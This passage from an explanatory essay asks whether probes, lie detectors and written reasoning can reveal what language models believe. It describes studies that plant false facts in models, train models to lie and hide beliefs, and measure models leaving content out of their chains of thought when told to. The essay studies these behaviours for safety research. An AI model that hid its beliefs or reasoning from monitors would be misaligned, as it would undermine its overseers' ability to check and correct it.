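Even a probe that tracked truth perfectly might not reveal a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. That person can forecast prices very well by reversing the uncle's predictions. The forecasts come entirely from the uncle's opinions, but he doesn't believe them, and he buys stocks based on his own predictions. Similarly, a probe may extract accurate information that the model never uses, like the wing signal in Dennett's locusts.

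### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein responded by asking what an internal state must be like to count as a belief. They set four standards, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* means that the state should mostly match the facts on questions the model ought to know the answer to. If a model's beliefs about ordinary matters were mostly false, they could not help explain why it performs well. Similarly, an interpreter starting on an unknown language assumes that the speaker is right about simple matters, such as whether it is raining, but not necessarily about harder ones, such as monetary policy.

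*Coherence* means the answers should fit together. If a probe indicates that the model accepts "the cup is to the right of the dog", it should indicate the same for "the dog is to the left of the cup" and the opposite for the negation. It should also work on combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can test coherence without knowing the truth. For example, they don't know whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but a coherent model shouldn't accept both.

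*Uniformity* means that the same method of reading beliefs should work across subjects. Without it, researchers would have no reason to trust a probe trained on geography when they use it on statements about job applicants. Herrmann and Levinstein saw weak evidence against uniformity in work by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found that the truth direction for ordinary statements about cities differed from the one for negated statements about the same cities. A model might track truth in several ways, in which case it would have beliefs in some sense, but researchers would have to find each way separately.

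*Use* means that the model should rely on the state as one relies on a belief. Researchers can test this by altering the state and observing what the model does. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If researchers shift its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward "false", and it then recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence that it was using those activations. Marks and Tegmark ran a simpler version of this test, in which they altered activations thought to represent truth and measured whether the model changed its verdict on a statement.

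The last standard is the most important for sincerity and the hardest to test thoroughly. An honest model and a deceptive one both benefit from accurate beliefs, but they use them to produce opposite answers. Predicting how a belief should affect the output therefore requires knowing something about the model's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann found a similar problem in using people's choices to infer what they want.

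These standards would also help with people. In Dennett's story, the Pledge of Allegiance might be stored accurately in a man's brain but fail the standard of use. To find out whether a draft applicant's brain response met that standard, an examiner would have to alter the response safely and see whether the applicant still acted like a pacifist, whereas the equivalent experiment on a language model takes a few lines of code.

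### How deeply a model believes a planted fact

Planting beliefs lets researchers test a probe on false statements the model supposedly accepts. In *Believe It or Not* (October 2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues tested how well such planting works. They tried to plant 24 false facts, one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible news items, such as the claim that the golfer Dustin Johnson had turned down a new league in 2022. Others contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

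They compared three methods. The first put a persuasive description of the false fact into the model's instructions, using the most effective of 20 versions. The second altered specific parts of the model directly. The third trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as textbooks and news articles, that presented the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

The researchers tested whether the model believed that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. Besides asking it directly, they had it write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. They also challenged the belief in one test by telling the model that it had recently learned something false and should answer from common sense. In another, they had a second model argue against the planted fact over four rounds of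 conversation.

The model used all but the most absurd false facts in its work, both when it was instructed to accept them and when it was trained on invented documents containing them. When challenged, the instructed model often abandoned the facts, while the model trained on documents usually defended them. Directly altering the model worked poorly throughout. In a second model, longer reasoning made little difference to facts planted with documents. That model sometimes mentioned that 350°F was the usual advice but still settled on the false figure of 450°F.

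The researchers also trained an ordinary truth probe on 200 general-knowledge questions. In both the model trained on documents and the one only given instructions, the probe classified most of the planted falsehoods as true and the facts they replaced as false. It therefore didn't distinguish a belief that survived argument from one that didn't. The probe may have been detecting what the model was treating as true for the moment, much as a brain scan might record a passing judgment rather than a lasting conviction.

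Slocum and colleagues got better results with a stricter probe. They planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, added 20 topics they hadn't planted, and searched for any direction that separated true from false on topics left out of training. The probe identified most of the planted falsehoods, but it missed all of the false claims about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The model didn't necessarily disbelieve the falsehoods the probe identified. The invented documents used more words that express surprise than normal web pages do, and the probe may have picked up traces of that style.

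Some results were mixed. The model with the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to find mistakes in a text. This resembles the case of Juliet, the professor who argues for racial equality but doesn't expect her black students to do well. A yes-or-no answer to whether the model believed the law would leave out one of these two behaviors.

### Playing Darwin

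A model can also play a character who would disagree with its usual answers. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (June 2026), Sturgeon, Africa and Black studied 15 characters: ten historical figures, such as Darwin, and five typical people of a period. For each character, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and 120 on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

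They scaled the probe's output so that 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. They also had the model assert a claim, told it that many experts disagreed, and recorded whether it stood by the claim. In a third test, they asked it a question whose answer depended on the claim.

When told to be a character such as Darwin, Llama 3.3 70B answered questions about its name, birthplace and occupation in character every time. But neither these instructions nor training on 300 in-character answers changed its internal representation of truth much. Training the model on a written description of the character's outlook and on self-descriptions in the character's voice had a larger effect.

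The researchers compared these with emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, here harmful medical advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. For that model, they used false statements about topics such as historical atrocities.

| Training | Shift toward "true" on the probe | Stood by false claims | Reasoned from false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | 0.05 | 14% | 34.5% |
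| Thorough character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Harmful medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The first row looks like acting. The model often withdrew a claim while still speaking as the character, and it stood by 65 percent of the true statements that the character would have accepted. The third row looks more like a change of opinion. However, the shift of 0.28 is for falsehoods about historical evils, which shifted the most, and even these remained well short of the typical true statement.

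The second row is harder to interpret because the model given thorough character training defended its false claims slightly more often than the misaligned model did, but its probe score shifted less than half as far. Someone who looked only at behavior would judge the two models about equally convinced. For the model trained on in-character answers, probe scores and behavior agreed weakly. That model defended about 7 percent of claims with fairly low probe scores and 27 percent of those with fairly high ones.

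Sturgeon and colleagues found that instructions barely changed their probe's reading, whereas the probe used by Slocum and colleagues classified most facts that came from instructions as true. The studies placed statements in different parts of the conversation, but Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they rescored their statements in the other format. The content of the instructions may matter more than the placement of the statements. A paragraph arguing for a false fact gives the model a reason to treat that fact as true, while an instruction to be Darwin includes no argument that the aether exists.

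Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes might track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it. Training also moved the truth direction. In the misaligned Llama model, the cosine between the old and new directions was about 0.58, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The researchers therefore fitted new probes to models whose training had changed, and checked that the old probe also showed the main effect.

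### Models trained to lie

Detecting a lie is harder than probing for truth, because it requires showing that a model asserted something it believed to be false. Researchers usually test lie detectors on models they have told or trained to lie. In June 2026, three researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) argued that many of these models may not have been lying.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) note that a model trained to claim the sky is green might still believe it is blue, might have come to believe it is green, or might have learned to produce the sentence without any sense that it is false. The model is lying only in the first case. They examined seven families of publicly available test models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding, so a detector that reported no lie in such a model may have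 been right.

They then trained 13 models of their own, with hidden behaviors that showed up in their written reasoning. One had the hidden belief that the user was a woman. When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasoned that it knew this and should deny it, then answered that it had no information. Because the researchers had trained it on such reasoning, they also looked for the belief in its other answers. When a user asked it to translate a sentence about visiting a bakery into French, it used feminine word forms. On new questions of this kind, the models with a hidden belief about gender acted on it 60 percent of the time when built on one version of the underlying model and 78 percent when built on a later one.

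For comparison, they instructed 31 models to lie in answer to trivia questions that the models could answer correctly under neutral instructions. They tried three detectors that rely on activations or on the probabilities of words. One was a standard probe from Apollo Research, a safety organization. The second, their own, asked the model "did you lie?" and read its activations as it answered. The third asked 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and looked for an unusual pattern in how strongly the model favored each answer. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing scores 50 percent. The median scores were:

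| Detector | Lies on instruction | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 85% | 52% |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 81% | 65% |
| Unrelated questions | 85% | 50% |

The drop has more than one cause. When the researchers instructed models to keep the secret about gender instead of training them to, the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still did little better than chance. Those two detectors seem to have had trouble with this kind of lie, however it arose. The "did you lie?" probe scored 85 percent on the instructed models, so its decline on the trained ones is better evidence that training a lie into a model makes the lie harder to detect.

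The cutoff was also part of the problem. The Apollo probe's area under the curve was still 75 percent on the trained models, so it usually scored a lie above an honest answer. But the researchers had set its cutoff using ordinary answers, and with that cutoff it classified hardly better than chance. Someone with enough known lies from the same model could choose a better cutoff, but would then have less need for the detector.

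A fourth method, in which another language model read the whole transcript, including the written reasoning, scored 82 percent on the trained models. Cooney and colleagues caution that this is partly a result of how they chose the models, because they had discarded any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. This gave an advantage to a judge that read the reasoning. They call this a form of circularity, because proving that a model holds a hidden belief is already a kind of lie detection, so researchers can test detectors only on lies that are detectable in some other way.

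On instructed lies, though, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. Cooney and colleagues think detectors could still contribute to a wider investigation of a model, but are far from supporting claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with 95 percent confidence. They also found an error in the published code for the Apollo probe. The probe was originally reported to catch at least 96 percent of lies while flagging 1 percent of honest answers, but correcting the error reduced the share of lies caught to 73.2 percent. If one answer in 1,000 were a lie, only about 7 percent of the answers the corrected detector flagged would be lies.

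Their tests didn't include training a model against a detector. Such training may teach the model to avoid detection rather than to stop lying, as Goodhart's law suggests.

### Written reasoning as a signal

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can be easier to interpret than activations. It works as a signal of belief only if the model needs to write down the important steps and doesn't control which ones appear, and both conditions are becoming less likely to hold.

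In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented that lack of control as reassuring. By December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some were weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

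According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote out no working when it solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving out specified content when told to, although this was hard to sustain over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't measure how often models do this without an instruction.

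The trend will probably continue. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) links better unwritten reasoning to improvements in basic text prediction and to some changes in model design. Training by reward or on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. A judge that reads transcripts, like the one that did best in Cooney and colleagues' tests, would then have less evidence.

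### What changes when the subject is a person

Recording noise, blood vessels, nervousness and fatigue can distort readings from a brain, but not from a language model. Repeating a test exactly gives the same reading, so test-retest reliability is nearly perfect, but that is little evidence that a probe measures belief. Rephrasing the statement is a more useful check, and the early probes failed a simple version of it.

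As with brain signals, researchers need an independent way to check what a language model believes. When they plant a belief, they know what they tried to teach the model, but they still need evidence that it learned it. It is also hard to apply a detector to a new subject, whether a person or a model. Douglas and colleagues trained their software separately on each person's brain, and Cooney and colleagues trained their detectors separately for each model. With models, researchers must also ask whether a reading shows what the model believes or what the character it is playing believes, a question that seldom arises with a draft applicant.

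One proposal is to use CCS on people. Volunteers would consider opposite statements in a very powerful fMRI scanner while software searched for a pattern of brain activity that consistently separated the statements. Researchers would then check whether the pattern matched what the volunteers honestly said they believed, and whether it still matched those beliefs when they lied. The software wouldn't learn from the volunteers' answers, unlike in the experiments by Douglas and colleagues.

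Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. It would be difficult, because a scanning session yields perhaps 180 noisy recordings, and on LLaMA 30b, CCS mostly detected the word "not" even with hundreds of exact recordings to learn from. The experiment could still be informative, since people clearly do have beliefs. If a method couldn't find them in volunteers who were telling the truth, even with good recordings, that would be a reason to doubt that it finds beliefs in models. Success would be weaker evidence about models, because they are built very differently from brains.

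A method that relies on sentences might also miss beliefs that people can't put into words. After surgery to cut the connection between the two halves of the brain, some patients act on information they can't describe.
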